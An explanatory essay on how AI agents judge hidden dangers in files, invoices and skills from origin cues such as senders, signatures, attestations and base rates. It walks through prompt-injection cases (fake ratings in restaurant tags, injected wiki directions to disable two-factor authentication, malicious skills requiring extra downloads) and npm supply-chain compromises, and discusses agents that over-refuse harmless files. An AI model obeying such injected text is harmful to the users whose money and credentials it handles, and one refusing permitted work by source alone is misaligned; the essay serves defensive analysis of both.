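# How AI agents should judge hidden dangers from where things come from when they must act quickly

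## The problem and the ideas it needs

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, connected to tools that let it open files, run commands, send messages and spend money. Much of what it handles comes from outsiders, and some of this material is dangerous in ways that show only after the agent has acted. The agent often has to judge something by its source because it doesn't have time to inspect it.

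Suppose an agent files customs papers for a small importer. The port's system closes in one minute and won't accept the format of the cargo list. Either of two converter programs in the shared folder would fix the problem. One came from a freight firm that the importer has worked with for six years, and the other came from an address that nobody at the company has dealt with. A proper scan takes ten minutes, so the agent can't inspect either file in time. The only way to use a converter is to run it, which would also run any malicious code it contains. If the agent does nothing, the cargo sits in the port over the weekend and the importer pays for storage.

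Most people would pick the freight firm's file, and they would probably be right. But that file could still be too dangerous to run, since someone may have broken into the firm's email last week. And if the stranger's file had been the only one in the folder, the rule "prefer the supplier you know" would not have helped.

Provenance is the record or evidence of where a thing came from and who handled it. The customs agent has very little of it. It has a sender's address for each file, but no information about who wrote the program or who altered it on the way. An origin cue is an observable sign of provenance, such as the sender's address, a download site, a digital signature or a supplier's name on an invoice. A hidden hazard is a possible harm that the agent cannot observe directly before it has to act, in this case the malicious code that may be in the file.

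The harness is the program around the language model that passes it tasks, runs its commands and returns the results. The model can reach files only through the harness, so the harness may hold facts about a file's provenance that the model never receives, such as which server the file came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record what agents do, distinguishes the records that a harness writes as events happen from an agent's own statements about its sources, and ranks the agent's statements as the weakest kind.

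Before weighing any cue, the agent needs a rough estimate of the base rate, which is the share of comparable cases that turn out to be harmful. The agent has to choose which cases count as comparable. The rate for everything that reaches the company by email may be very different from the rate for converter programs that business partners send, and the file itself doesn't determine which group to use. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, then combines the base rate with the strength of the cue. Calibration is the match between the probabilities an agent states and what happens. For example, about one in ten of the files that a well-calibrated agent gives a 10 percent chance of being harmful should turn out to be harmful. A single case can't show whether an agent is well calibrated, so even if the freight firm's file turns out to be infected, a low estimate may still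 have been a good one.

### Evidence, authority and inspection

"Can the agent trust this?" usually combines three questions. The evidence question is how likely something from this source is to be harmful. The source authority question is whether this source has permission to settle the decision at hand. The inspection question is whether this particular item is harmful, whoever sent it.

Suppose the importer's agent also pays the bills. The freight firm's usual clerk emails an invoice with a note that the firm has changed banks and a new account number. The source is reassuring, since this address has sent honest invoices for six years. But the importer has a rule that account numbers come only from its supplier register, which the finance staff update after a phone call. The clerk's email therefore has authority over how much the firm is asking for but not over where the money goes, however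 honest the clerk is. Whether the new account belongs to the freight firm is a separate question, which the agent can answer only if somebody checks.

Small changes to the story pull the three answers apart:

| Situation | Evidence: does the source look dangerous? | Authority: may it settle where the money goes? | Inspection: what does a check find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual clerk sends a new account number | No | No | The firm did change banks |
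| A thief writes from the clerk's mailbox | No | No | The account is the thief's |
| An unknown firm bills for a part that a manager ordered yesterday | Somewhat | No | The bill matches the order and is harmless |
| The importer's own register has two digits swapped | No | Yes | The money would go to the wrong account |

The last row is the one that people tend to forget. A source can have full authority and still be wrong.

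Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, describe a similar case in which an email agent has to send a contract to Alice. The agent has a trusted directory entry for her, an old address left over in its memory, and an unverified note naming other recipients. The old address has no bearing on whether to send an email, but it conflicts with the directory on where to send it. Liao and colleagues therefore assign authority separately for each decision. They also point out that evidence without authority need not be false or malicious, and the old address may still work.

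*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives an example in which ignoring authority causes harm. A user asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. A poorly rated restaurant controls the descriptive tags on its own listing and writes a much better platform rating into them. Nothing in the tags looks like a command, so a safety check for hijacked instructions lets the order through. The order also looks sensible given the false rating. Kariyappa and colleagues locate the fault in the tags field, which has no authority to establish a platform rating, "regardless of whether the claim is factually true."

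AI companies' rules for their models also mix the question of whether a source is reliable with the question of whether it has authority to give instructions, though the two can be separated. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its public statement of how Claude models should behave, Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. This is advice about evidence, while the next sentence covers authority. Claude should treat any instructions inside a document or a tool's output as information rather than commands, so even a perfectly reliable tool has no authority to give it orders.

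OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, ranks instructions by who gave them and puts tool outputs and quoted text at the bottom, under the label "No Authority." A user can give such text authority, but only within limits. In one of the document's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added directions to switch off two-factor authentication. The user has delegated authority to the page and an internal wiki is normally a good source, but the added directions are harmful. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice this by reading the page, and to check with the user before changing anything. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the edition of 29 October 2026 with an earlier one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

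The term "source authority" has different meanings in different fields, which can mislead people who read across them. *AuthorityBench* (2026), a test of how well language models recognise authoritative sources, defines it as a measure of a publisher's credibility, governance and influence. This usage goes back to work in information science on whom people regard as knowledgeable. In the terms of the invoice case, authority in this sense is evidence. Liao and colleagues use the term to mean permission, which even a highly credible source may lack.

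### Why agents meet the problem more often than chatbots

Chatbots raise a version of this problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbot conversations, notes that the same assistant may make a claim, name an authority for it and describe the supporting evidence, which leaves the reader with little independent evidence for judging the claim. But a person can still judge a chatbot's answer before acting on it, whereas an agent that believes the same bad source may act, for example by paying an invoice, before anyone has checked.

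OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* borrows two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Outside text is the usual source. Following a link, using a tool and sending information to a third party are sinks. A chatbot with no tools has few sinks, and each tool a developer adds to make an agent useful may add another.

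Some of these actions can't be undone. The importer's agent can delete a bad converter program, but it can't recall the passwords the program has already sent to a stranger. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and lean towards asking the user before any consequential action when it's unclear where an instruction came from. (Mowshowitz reports that the October 2026 edition changed the rule on side effects so that a user can explicitly override it.) Asking helps only when somebody is there to answer, and in the customs case the agent has a minute and the person who could answer may be at lunch.

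Agents may also lack labels showing where text came from. The layout of a news page shows a person which parts are articles and which are advertisements, and years of browsing have taught the person to give the advertisements less weight. Kariyappa and colleagues observe that a browser tool may combine the article, advertisements, menus and readers' comments into one run of text. The agent then has to guess who wrote each part from the wording alone, and an attacker can choose wording that misleads it. The programmer Willison (2025) wrote more generally in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model receives ends up in a single sequence of tokens, or small units of text, and that models could not reliably rank the instructions in that sequence by where they came from. Developers have worked on this since, but they still normally give models a single sequence, so any label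 of origin has to remain usable within it.

Long tasks make the labels harder to keep. An agent may read a web page on Monday, store a note about it, and act on the note on Thursday, when only the note is left. Wang and colleagues warn that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. A log that shows which note led to which payment would help an investigator afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the note was reliable.

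### Two opposite errors

An agent can trust too readily. It might run the freight firm's converter because the name is familiar, although someone has broken into the firm, or pay into the new account because the clerk has always been honest. Words such as "verified" or "official" in a text can have the same effect even when nobody has verified anything. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about agents that look things up to be more accurate. If an agent takes a mere claim of verification as reliable evidence, the lookup can introduce the error it was meant to prevent.

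An agent can also reject harmless things because of their source. Treating a harmless case as dangerous is a false alarm. The stranger's converter may be clean, perhaps shared by a customer who had the same trouble with the port last month. If it were clean and the only file in the folder, an agent that refuses everything unfamiliar would have left the cargo on the quay needlessly. The same work on authority bias says the aim should not be to make agents ignore external information, because a reliable source may correct a mistake or supply something the model never learned.

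Anthropic's guidance for Claude treats being overly cautious as just as real a risk as being harmful, so an agent can't assume that refusing is safe. The guidance lists judging a request harmful from superficial features as one form of overcaution. It also warns against severe or irreversible harm during an agent's task. Anthropic wrote the point about superficial features with people's requests in mind, but it also applies to files and invoices. An unfamiliar sender's address may be a superficial feature or a useful warning, and the agent needs some way to tell which.

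Given the same cues, a stricter rule about unfamiliar sources lets fewer harmful files through but turns away more harmless ones. People are more likely to notice when the agent runs a harmful file, because that may well lead to a locked computer or a missing payment. If the agent refuses a harmless file, nobody has much reason to open it later and find out that it was fine. An overcautious agent can therefore look careful for a long time. When the agent bases its caution on the sender's group and ignores what is known about the item, this can become stereotyping by origin, which requires separate tests to detect.

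### Where the ideas come from

No single literature covers this subject, and even the work on AI agents is scattered across several fields. Wang and colleagues find relevant work in research on attribution, which links a claim to its source and usually takes the source as given; observability, which records what an agent did; information flow, which tracks where untrusted data spreads; and memory. One of these groups calls a retrieved passage "evidence", another calls the same passage "context", and the security researchers call it a "taint source".

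Research on source credibility is much older, and *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of which sources language models prefer when facts conflict, traces it to work by Hovland and Weiss in 1951. Early researchers gave people conflicting reports from newspapers, radio and television and asked which they found most believable. Later work separated presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report. The customs agent has only presumed credibility to go on for the stranger's file, but it has six years of dealings with the freight firm, which is better than either kind. Research on websites also found that people fall back on rules of thumb when evaluating a source properly takes too much time or effort, which fits the situation of an agent with one minute left.

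Software supply-chain security studies how attackers corrupt programs on the way from author to user, and it has produced signatures and build records that let a recipient check where a program came from. Probability theory shows how to combine a base rate with a cue, and decision theory shows how to act on the result when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Philosophers who write on the ethics of statistical generalisation ask when it is fair to judge an individual, mostly meaning a person, by facts about a group. Fair treatment also matters to a small supplier whose invoices every agent rejects, though not to a converter program.

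## What each origin cue shows and how easily it is faked

The customs agent had one cue for each file, the sender's address. An agent that installs software or pays suppliers may see many more, and some are much harder to fake than others. It helps to sort them into three grades. A claimed fact has no support beyond something that the sender, or someone posing as the sender, could have written. An authenticated fact has a technical check behind it, which ties the item to a particular domain, account or cryptographic key. An independently confirmed fact has support from somebody who doesn't rely on the source, such as the finance clerk who phones the freight firm on a number already in the company's files. (Phoning the number printed in the suspicious email confirms nothing.)

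Each grade applies to one fact about an item, so one item can have several grades. For example, a mail server may authenticate the domain that sent a converter program, but the sender's assurance that the program is clean remains a claim.

| Cue | Usual grade | What an imitation takes | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's display name | Claimed | Typing it | Nothing to check |
| Mail domain that passes the standard checks | Authenticated | A lookalike domain, or access to a real mailbox | Under a second |
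| Name on a registry or marketplace | Authenticated to an account, at best | A free account and a similar name | About a second |
| Supplier's age and trading record | Claimed on its website, confirmed in the buyer's own books | Patience, or control of an old business | Seconds to minutes |
| Reviews, stars and downloads | Claimed | Fake accounts or automated downloads | Seconds |
| Route of arrival | Authenticated if the harness recorded it | A way into a trusted channel | Under a second |
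| Signature from the expected key | Authenticated | The private key, or control of whoever uses it | Seconds |
| Attestation from the expected builder | Authenticated | Control of code inside the real build | Seconds |
| List of components, declared official channels | Claimed unless signed | Writing a text file | Seconds to read, far longer to verify |
| Answer from a known phone number | Independently confirmed | Fooling the person who answers | Minutes to days |

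The times are rough estimates for an agent whose harness already has the right tool.

### Names, addresses and domains

Anyone can type the freight firm's name into the name field of an email. The address beside it is nearly as easy to forge unless the receiving mail server checks it. Email has three standard checks. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a signature to each message that recipients can check using a key published under the domain. DMARC links those results to the address the reader sees and lets the owner publish a policy for messages that fail. Under the strictest policy, receiving servers block such messages before delivery, according to Sendmarc, which sells DMARC tools. The receiving server usually writes the results into the message's hidden headers, where a harness can read them.

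A pass shows that the message came through systems that the domain's owner authorised. It doesn't show that the domain is the one the agent has in mind, because an attacker can register a lookalike for a few dollars and pass every check with it. It also doesn't show who wrote the message, because someone who had broken into the freight clerk's email account would pass all three checks.

Failing SPF or DMARC is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, since many honest domains are badly set up. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare tracked 230 billion daily threats and here is what it found* reports that Cloudflare, which filters mail for businesses, analysed 450 million emails and found that 43% failed SPF and 46% failed DMARC. Cloudflare classes only about one message in twenty as malicious, so unless this sample was very unusual, most of the emails that failed were not malicious.

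Some domain endings carry more information. Cloudflare found that nearly all the mail it saw in 2025 from addresses ending in .christmas or .lol was spam or malicious. An agent can check an ending instantly, but an attacker who learns of the check can easily evade it by buying a domain with a different ending.

### Registries and marketplaces

Programmers usually download software from package registries rather than from its author's own site. These registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are public stores where anyone may publish. Agents have a newer equivalent, marketplaces for skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a task. A package's presence on a registry shows that an account with the right to publish under that name put it there, but it is little evidence of who controls the account.

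Opening an account is very easy, although registries have made imitation somewhat harder. PyPI (2025) described automatic checks for new project names that closely resemble existing ones, and for expired domains, which a stranger could buy to take over accounts registered with email addresses at those domains. PyPI has since begun refusing disposable email addresses. These measures make mass registration harder, but they don't stop a patient person with an ordinary email address.

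Many skill marketplaces have a different weakness because they link to files on GitHub instead of hosting them. GitHub is a site where programmers share code in project folders called repositories. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and found 121 whose links led to seven repositories under abandoned account names. A stranger could have registered those names and put new files at the old addresses, so the researchers registered the names themselves. Users had downloaded one of the affected skills 2,032 times. ClawHub, another marketplace, distributes its own copies and so depends less on who owns an outside address. Even if an agent remembers an address as safe, it should check whether the same person still controls it.

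### Track record, reviews and popularity

A long record shows how a supplier behaved under the people then in charge. An outsider can't easily add to the freight firm's six years of honest invoices, because they are in the importer's own books. "Established 1998" on a supplier's website is only a claim. A public company register can confirm the date, usually within a minute or so, but a thief can buy an old company or break into one.

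A software package's release history is a similar cue, but it is easier to fake. Xygeni, a security vendor, reports that attackers in 2025 published dozens of nearly identical versions of their packages, partly to make them look established. Reviews are also easy to fake, and a seller may even control the field where its rating appears, like the restaurant in the noodle example.

Popularity should help in principle, since a program with many users gives other people a chance to find a problem first, but the evidence from skill marketplaces is discouraging. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 19.3% of all skills on the marketplace Skills.sh had been flagged by at least one security scanner. The rate was 21.4% for skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, and 16.2% for skills with more than 1,000 installations. They also compared the repositories of flagged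 skills with a random set and found no distinctive pattern in size, age, activity or popularity. Most of the flags were probably mistaken, so these results don't show whether popular skills are safer, but they do suggest that stars are a poor way to decide which warnings to believe.

### The route an item took

A file in the company's shared folder looks internal even if an outsider emailed it in that morning. The route it took matters because different routes have different checks. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* quotes Microsoft's warning about attacks through Teams, its workplace chat program. Chat messages typically bypass company email filters, and they look as if a colleague had started the conversation. An agent may therefore be wrong to trust a chat message more than an email.

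A skill from a trusted marketplace can still require a download from an untrusted source. *MalSkillBench*, a 2026 collection of malicious skills, includes 703 found in circulation. It reports that 607 of these described a harmless-looking task and then required the user or agent to install something else first. The marketplace's name is evidence only about the skill's folder, so the agent has to judge the extra download separately, using whatever cues that download has.

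If the harness didn't record a file's route and the agent's only evidence is a sentence in a document saying the file came from the finance department, that sentence is a claim like any other.

### How to check a signature and an attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. To sign a release, the publisher's software computes a hash of the file, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file at all, and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash. The recipient's software then works in three steps:

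1. It computes the hash of the file that arrived.
2. It uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash. If it does, whoever held the private key signed exactly this file.
3. It compares the public key with the one the project normally uses, which it should get from somewhere other than the download.

People can easily forget the last step, which is to check that the signature comes from an identity the project has declared. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) studied whether coding assistants look at such signals, using copies of real projects signed by an identity the project had not declared. These signatures are valid but belong to the wrong person, which is what anyone who checked a forged or hijacked release would find.

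An attestation applies the same idea to the way a package was built. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to an art historian's record of a painting's owners, with the aim of tracing a package back to the exact source code behind it. On npm the process, which npm's *Generating provenance statements* describes, runs roughly like this:

1. A cloud build service assembles the package from a public repository and issues a short-lived token that identifies the job.
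2. Sigstore, a free public signing service, checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate containing the build's details.
3. The build signs a statement that ties the package's hash to the repository, the version of the source code and the build instructions. Sigstore adds an entry to a public log that makes later tampering evident.
4. The user's software recomputes the hash and checks it against the statement, along with the signature, the certificate and the log entry.
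5. The user, or a policy that the user has set, compares the named repository and builder with the expected ones.

The user can then follow the link and read the source code, if there is time. When someone views the record on npm's site, npm also looks up the linked source and shows an error if the owner has deleted it or made it private (GitHub, 2023).

The automatic part is fast. In npm's sample output, one command checks 1,267 packages in six seconds. All of them have valid registry signatures, which show that npm distributed the files, but only 74 have attestations. Attestations are uncommon elsewhere too. PyPI counted them on 17% of uploads in 2025, and in an earlier check of 30 research software projects, Shan found two with signed releases and one with an attestation. For now, a missing attestation is weak evidence of danger, because most harmless packages don't have one either.

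A valid attestation shows who built a package and from what. But a criminal can write malware in a public repository, build it on a respectable service and receive a valid attestation for it. npm warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code." OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, tells users that they must still follow the links and judge for themselves.

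Publishers may also supply a list of components, known as a software bill of materials, which an agent can check for parts with known faults. They may also supply a file naming the project's official channels, which helps an agent spot an announcement from the wrong account. The publisher writes both, so someone who makes a malicious copy of a project can include their own versions.

In skills, such statements can differ widely from the contents. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,061 skills with readable headers and found that only 770 declared any of the tools they use. They then had a language model read each skill's files to infer what the skill could do, and by that measure 59% of the declarations left something out. Nobody checks the declarations, so an honest author may not bother to complete them.

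### Malicious releases with genuine credentials

On 11 May 2026, attackers took about six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript libraries. The releases went out through TanStack's legitimate publishing identity, according to the project's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). Anyone who installed one ran a program that collected passwords and access keys. NIST's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the same account.

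The packages also had valid attestations. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard that npm's attestations follow, reviewed them afterwards and found that they correctly named TanStack's repository, its release procedure and GitHub's build machines. The attackers' code ran inside the real build, and the attestations couldn't show that the build was doing something the maintainers had never intended. An agent that accepted packages only from the expected builder would have accepted these.

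SLSA disputes some reports from the time that the attestations met its Build Level 3. npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, which ties a package to its real repository and so defeats an impostor who registers a similar package elsewhere. Level 3 also requires the build service to prevent builds from affecting each other or accessing signing keys. SLSA argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but its argument is specific, and it concedes that even Level 3 can't show whether the source code is malicious.

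Two other checks could have exposed the releases. The build jobs that published them had ended in failure, but the usual checking tools don't look at whether a job succeeded. Rebuilding the packages independently from the same source would also have produced files that differed from the published ones. Some third parties do such rebuilds, and a matching rebuild is the closest thing software has to independent confirmation of a build. An agent with only a minute can use this check only if somebody has already done the rebuild and published the result.

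Three weeks later, Red Hat, a large software company, had a similar problem. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports that someone used a compromised GitHub account to put malicious code into packages under one of the company's npm names. Ars Technica's *Dozens of Red Hat packages backdoored through its official NPM channel* (2026) notes that npm reserves this name for official Red Hat packages and that developers widely trust it. The name correctly identified the packages as Red Hat's, but it couldn't show that the person using the account was the employee who owned it. Red Hat removed the bad versions and said that, based on its findings so far, customers didn't need to do anything.

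In both cases the reassuring cues failed together. The TanStack releases had the right name, a genuine publishing account, valid attestations and years of good history, and one intrusion made all of these misleading. An agent that counted them as four separate reasons for confidence would have been far too confident. The age of the particular version would have been more useful. In its advisory, TanStack told users to go back to a version from before the attack, and the last good version of most of the packages dated from 15 March.

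### How many items are harmful

Reliable base rates are scarce. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful count for skills, covering every skill the researchers could collect from two community marketplaces. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) published ClawHub's automated review verdicts on its whole stock.

| Source of items | Date | Number examined | Harmful | Method |
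|---|---|---|---|---|
| skills.rest and skillsmp.com (Liu and colleagues) | January 2026 | 98,380 skills | 157 (0.16%) | Pattern search, test runs, then review by two people |
| ClawHub (Koc and colleagues) | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 skills | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (38%) | Verdict of a language model fed by three scanners |
| ClawHub and skillsmp.com (Pandey and colleagues) | July to August 2026 | 6,309 skills of middling popularity | About 5% malicious or suspicious | Score from a language model's reading |
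| New projects on PyPI | 2025 | Over 130,000 | Over 2,000 malware reports | Reports to staff, which may concern older projects or repeat each other |
| Email that Cloudflare analysed | 2025 | Not stated | 5.6% | Cloudflare's own detection |

Liu and colleagues searched the skills for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates. They ran these in an isolated environment baited with fake passwords, and 762 behaved in ways that warranted further review. Two of the researchers reviewed those by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious. The true number is probably higher, because they never ran the other 94,093 skills and a malicious program can stay inactive during a one-minute test. The confirmed rate was 0.08% on skills.rest and 0.19% on skillsmp.com. A single attacker accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, so one attacker stopping or starting could halve or double the rate.

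Scanners flag skills that could do damage, which often includes useful ones, so the 38% of ClawHub's skills with a "suspicious" verdict aren't necessarily malicious. *SkillsMetric* (2026) ran a scanner over the instruction files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75% of them. A manual check of those with the highest scores found mostly legitimate security tools. *After the Party* (2026) compared scanners with human reviewers, and even the humans' flags meant only that a case deserved review.

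Scanners also disagree with each other. Holzbauer and colleagues found that the scanners used on two marketplaces flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and all five flagged only 33 of them. Koc and colleagues found that 81.9% of the flagged skills on ClawHub had a flag from only one of three scanners, and they do not treat their figures as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

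Closer inspection can remove nearly all the flags. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to compare each of 2,887 flagged skills with the project around it, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage isn't a base rate either, because it covers only flagged skills. Other scanners do far better. Reviewers confirmed 400 of the 620 skills that the scanner in *MalSkills* (2026) flagged, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports that 83% of its flags were right in the cases reviewers could decide. A count of flags therefore isn't informative until somebody has checked a sample of them, and preferably a sample of the unflagged skills too.

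Even a count of confirmed cases can mislead without its date. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a claim that attackers had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills. ClawHub listed over 18,000 skills by March 2026 and over 67,000 by the end of May, so the same 800 would have been about 1% even if nobody had removed any. The early risk was still high. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by the security firm Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. An agent that applied the January figure from the other two marketplaces to ClawHub at that time would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 75.

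There is no comparable rate for npm. Help Net Security's *Open-source malware zeroes in on developer environments* gives the security firm Sonatype's count of more than 450,000 new malicious components across the open-source registries in 2025. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) gives ReversingLabs' count for the same year, which is just over 10,000. Part of the gap may come from how each firm counts mass-produced packages, since SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* mentions one account that published over 150,000 in a few days. Almost nobody installs most of these malicious packages. An agent that mainly uses well-known packages is much less likely to meet one than the totals suggest, and cases like TanStack are a greater concern for it.

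Rates of bad email depend heavily on the definition. Cloudflare's 5.6% covers malicious messages, while IT-Online reports the security firm Kaspersky's finding that 45% of email in 2025 was spam, most of which is merely unwanted. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion phishing threats in the first three months of 2026, but that can't be turned into a base rate without the number of messages it examined. All of these counts also come from automated scanners. They cover incoming mail before filtering, whereas an agent normally reads an inbox after a filter has removed much of the worst. The importer would get a better estimate by counting how many harmful messages reached its own inbox last year.

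## Estimating the danger from its origin

Bayes' rule adjusts a base rate for what the agent can see. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the number of harmful cases with the number of harmless ones. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999.

odds of harm after seeing the cue = odds of harm before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of harmful cases that have the cue divided by the share of harmless cases that have it. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate of danger, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

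### A worked example

In this invented example, one file in 1,000 of a certain kind is harmful. The warning sign is a mismatch between the sender and the channel the publisher has declared, such as a freight firm's converter that arrives from a private address although the firm tells customers to download it from its website. The mismatch appears in 40% of harmful files and 2% of harmless ones, so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 2, or 20. Seeing the mismatch raises the odds of harm from 1 to 999 to 20 to 999, and the probability from 0.1% to about 2%.

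Counting 100,000 files gives the same answer:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Files with the mismatch | 40 | 1,998 | 2% |
| Files without it | 60 | 97,902 | 0.06% |

Although this is a strong cue, only 2% of the files that show it are harmful. Whether that risk is too high depends on what the agent could lose by using the file or by avoiding it, which is a separate calculation.

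The absence of a mismatch is much weaker evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 98, or about 0.6, so the probability that a file is harmful falls only from 0.1% to 0.06%. Most of the harmful files in the example come through the proper channel, and an agent that treats a matching channel as proof of safety would run all 60.

### Neglecting the base rate

If harmful files are rare enough, a file with a cue that appears in 40% of harmful files and only 2% of harmless ones is still probably harmless. Many people would guess that it is probably harmful, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but even doctors often give the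 80% figure. People do better when they see counts of cases, as in the table above, and *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that counts help language models too.

Axelsson (1999) applied the point to intrusion detection, software that watches a computer system for break-ins. Break-ins are so rare among the events it examines that, on Axelsson's assumptions, its alarms would mean little unless it raised false alarms on at most about one in 100,000 harmless events. The requirement is looser in the file example. For half of the mismatched files to be harmful, the mismatch would have to appear in about one harmless file in 2,500, but it appears in one in 50.

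Language models can also make the opposite mistake. *CogBias* reports a 2024 finding that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) asked six open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them what share were by an AI. Each model was tested before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the stated share changed, the raw models adjusted their answers too little, and most of the post-trained ones adjusted too much. Judging authorship isn't the same as judging files, but the result is a reason to have the model supply the inputs and a short program do the multiplication.

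### Counting the same evidence twice

An agent with several cues can multiply their likelihood ratios together only if the cues are independent, meaning that seeing one cue in a harmful file doesn't make another more or less likely, and the same is true for harmless files. Cues about a file's origin often aren't independent in this way.

An official-looking name and logo on a file may not be independent evidence that it is harmless, because anyone who copies a firm's name from its website can easily copy the logo too. Suppose that each appears on 90% of harmless files and 30% of harmful ones, so that either one alone divides the odds of harm by 3. If the two always appear together, the logo adds no information once the agent has seen the name. An agent that multiplies the two factors anyway divides the odds by 9, so its estimate of the odds is a third of what it should be.

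Alarming cues can mislead in the same way. Suppose the agent also notices that the sender isn't in the company's address book, and this cue also has a ratio of 20. If both cues appear whenever somebody writes from a private account, the correct estimate is still 2%. Multiplying the two ratios together would wrongly raise it to 29%.

The correct method is to measure the second cue only among files that already show the first. An agent will rarely have the data for that. As a rough substitute, it can group all the cues that one forgery or break-in could produce and count the group once. In the TanStack attack, the four reassuring cues would all have gone into one group.

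Repetition is the simplest case of dependent evidence, and some models handle it badly. *Whose Facts Win?* tested 13 open-weight models, which generally believed a government source over a social media account when the two disagreed. When the researchers showed the account's statement twice, all 13 came to favour that statement, although no other source had supported it. Listing two accounts as joint sources of a single statement had much less effect, so the repeated text seems to have mattered more than the number of sources.

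Models may do better when the text states where each report came from. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In some versions two people relayed the same observation, and in others each relayed a separate one. Adding a second person who relayed the same observation changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 5.7 percentage points, while having that person relay a separate observation instead changed them by 58.7. The corresponding change for GPT-5.4 was 75 points. A harness that records which reports share an origin could therefore help, at least with some models.

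### Choosing which cases to compare

The base rate of 1 in 1,000 was for "files of a certain kind", and somebody had to choose the kind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* says it arises whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Many philosophers treat it as a fatal objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues that the main rival views have their own versions of the problem, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. An agent therefore still faces the problem if it calls its estimate a judgement.

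For the freight firm's converter, the importer's records might show the following (again, these figures are invented):

| Comparison group | Harmful files | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| This supplier | 0 of 60 | Too few cases |
| Converter programs from business partners | 1 in 1,000 | Mixes careful partners with careless ones |
| All files from the supplier's country | 1 in 200 | Mostly senders quite unlike the freight firm |

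All three rates could be accurate. The narrowest group looks the most relevant, but 60 clean files don't show that the rate is zero. Even if 5% of a supplier's files were harmful, it would have about one chance in 20 of sending 60 clean ones in a row. The country group has plenty of cases, but once the agent knows the supplier and the type of file, the country probably adds little. (Whether it would be fair to count it is a question for the ethics of group-based estimates.)

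Statisticians often combine a narrow group with a broader one. The agent can treat the broader group as earlier experience with this supplier, starting as though it had already seen one harmful file in 1,000. Adding the supplier's 60 clean files gives 1 in 1,060, or 0.094%. Six years of good conduct barely change the estimate because harmful files were so rare to begin with. If partners differ a lot from one another, the broader group should count for less. At a tenth of the weight, the agent starts from 0.1 harmful files in 100, and the estimate falls to about 0.06%.

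The choice of group also determines which cues the agent may still count. If the base rate already describes files from unknown senders, the agent can't raise it again because the sender is unknown. The likelihood ratio should come from the same group too. A mismatch that appears in 2% of harmless files from large software companies might appear in 20% of those from small freight firms, whose staff use private addresses more often. The ratio would then be 2 instead of 20.

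### Treating unknown sources as hostile

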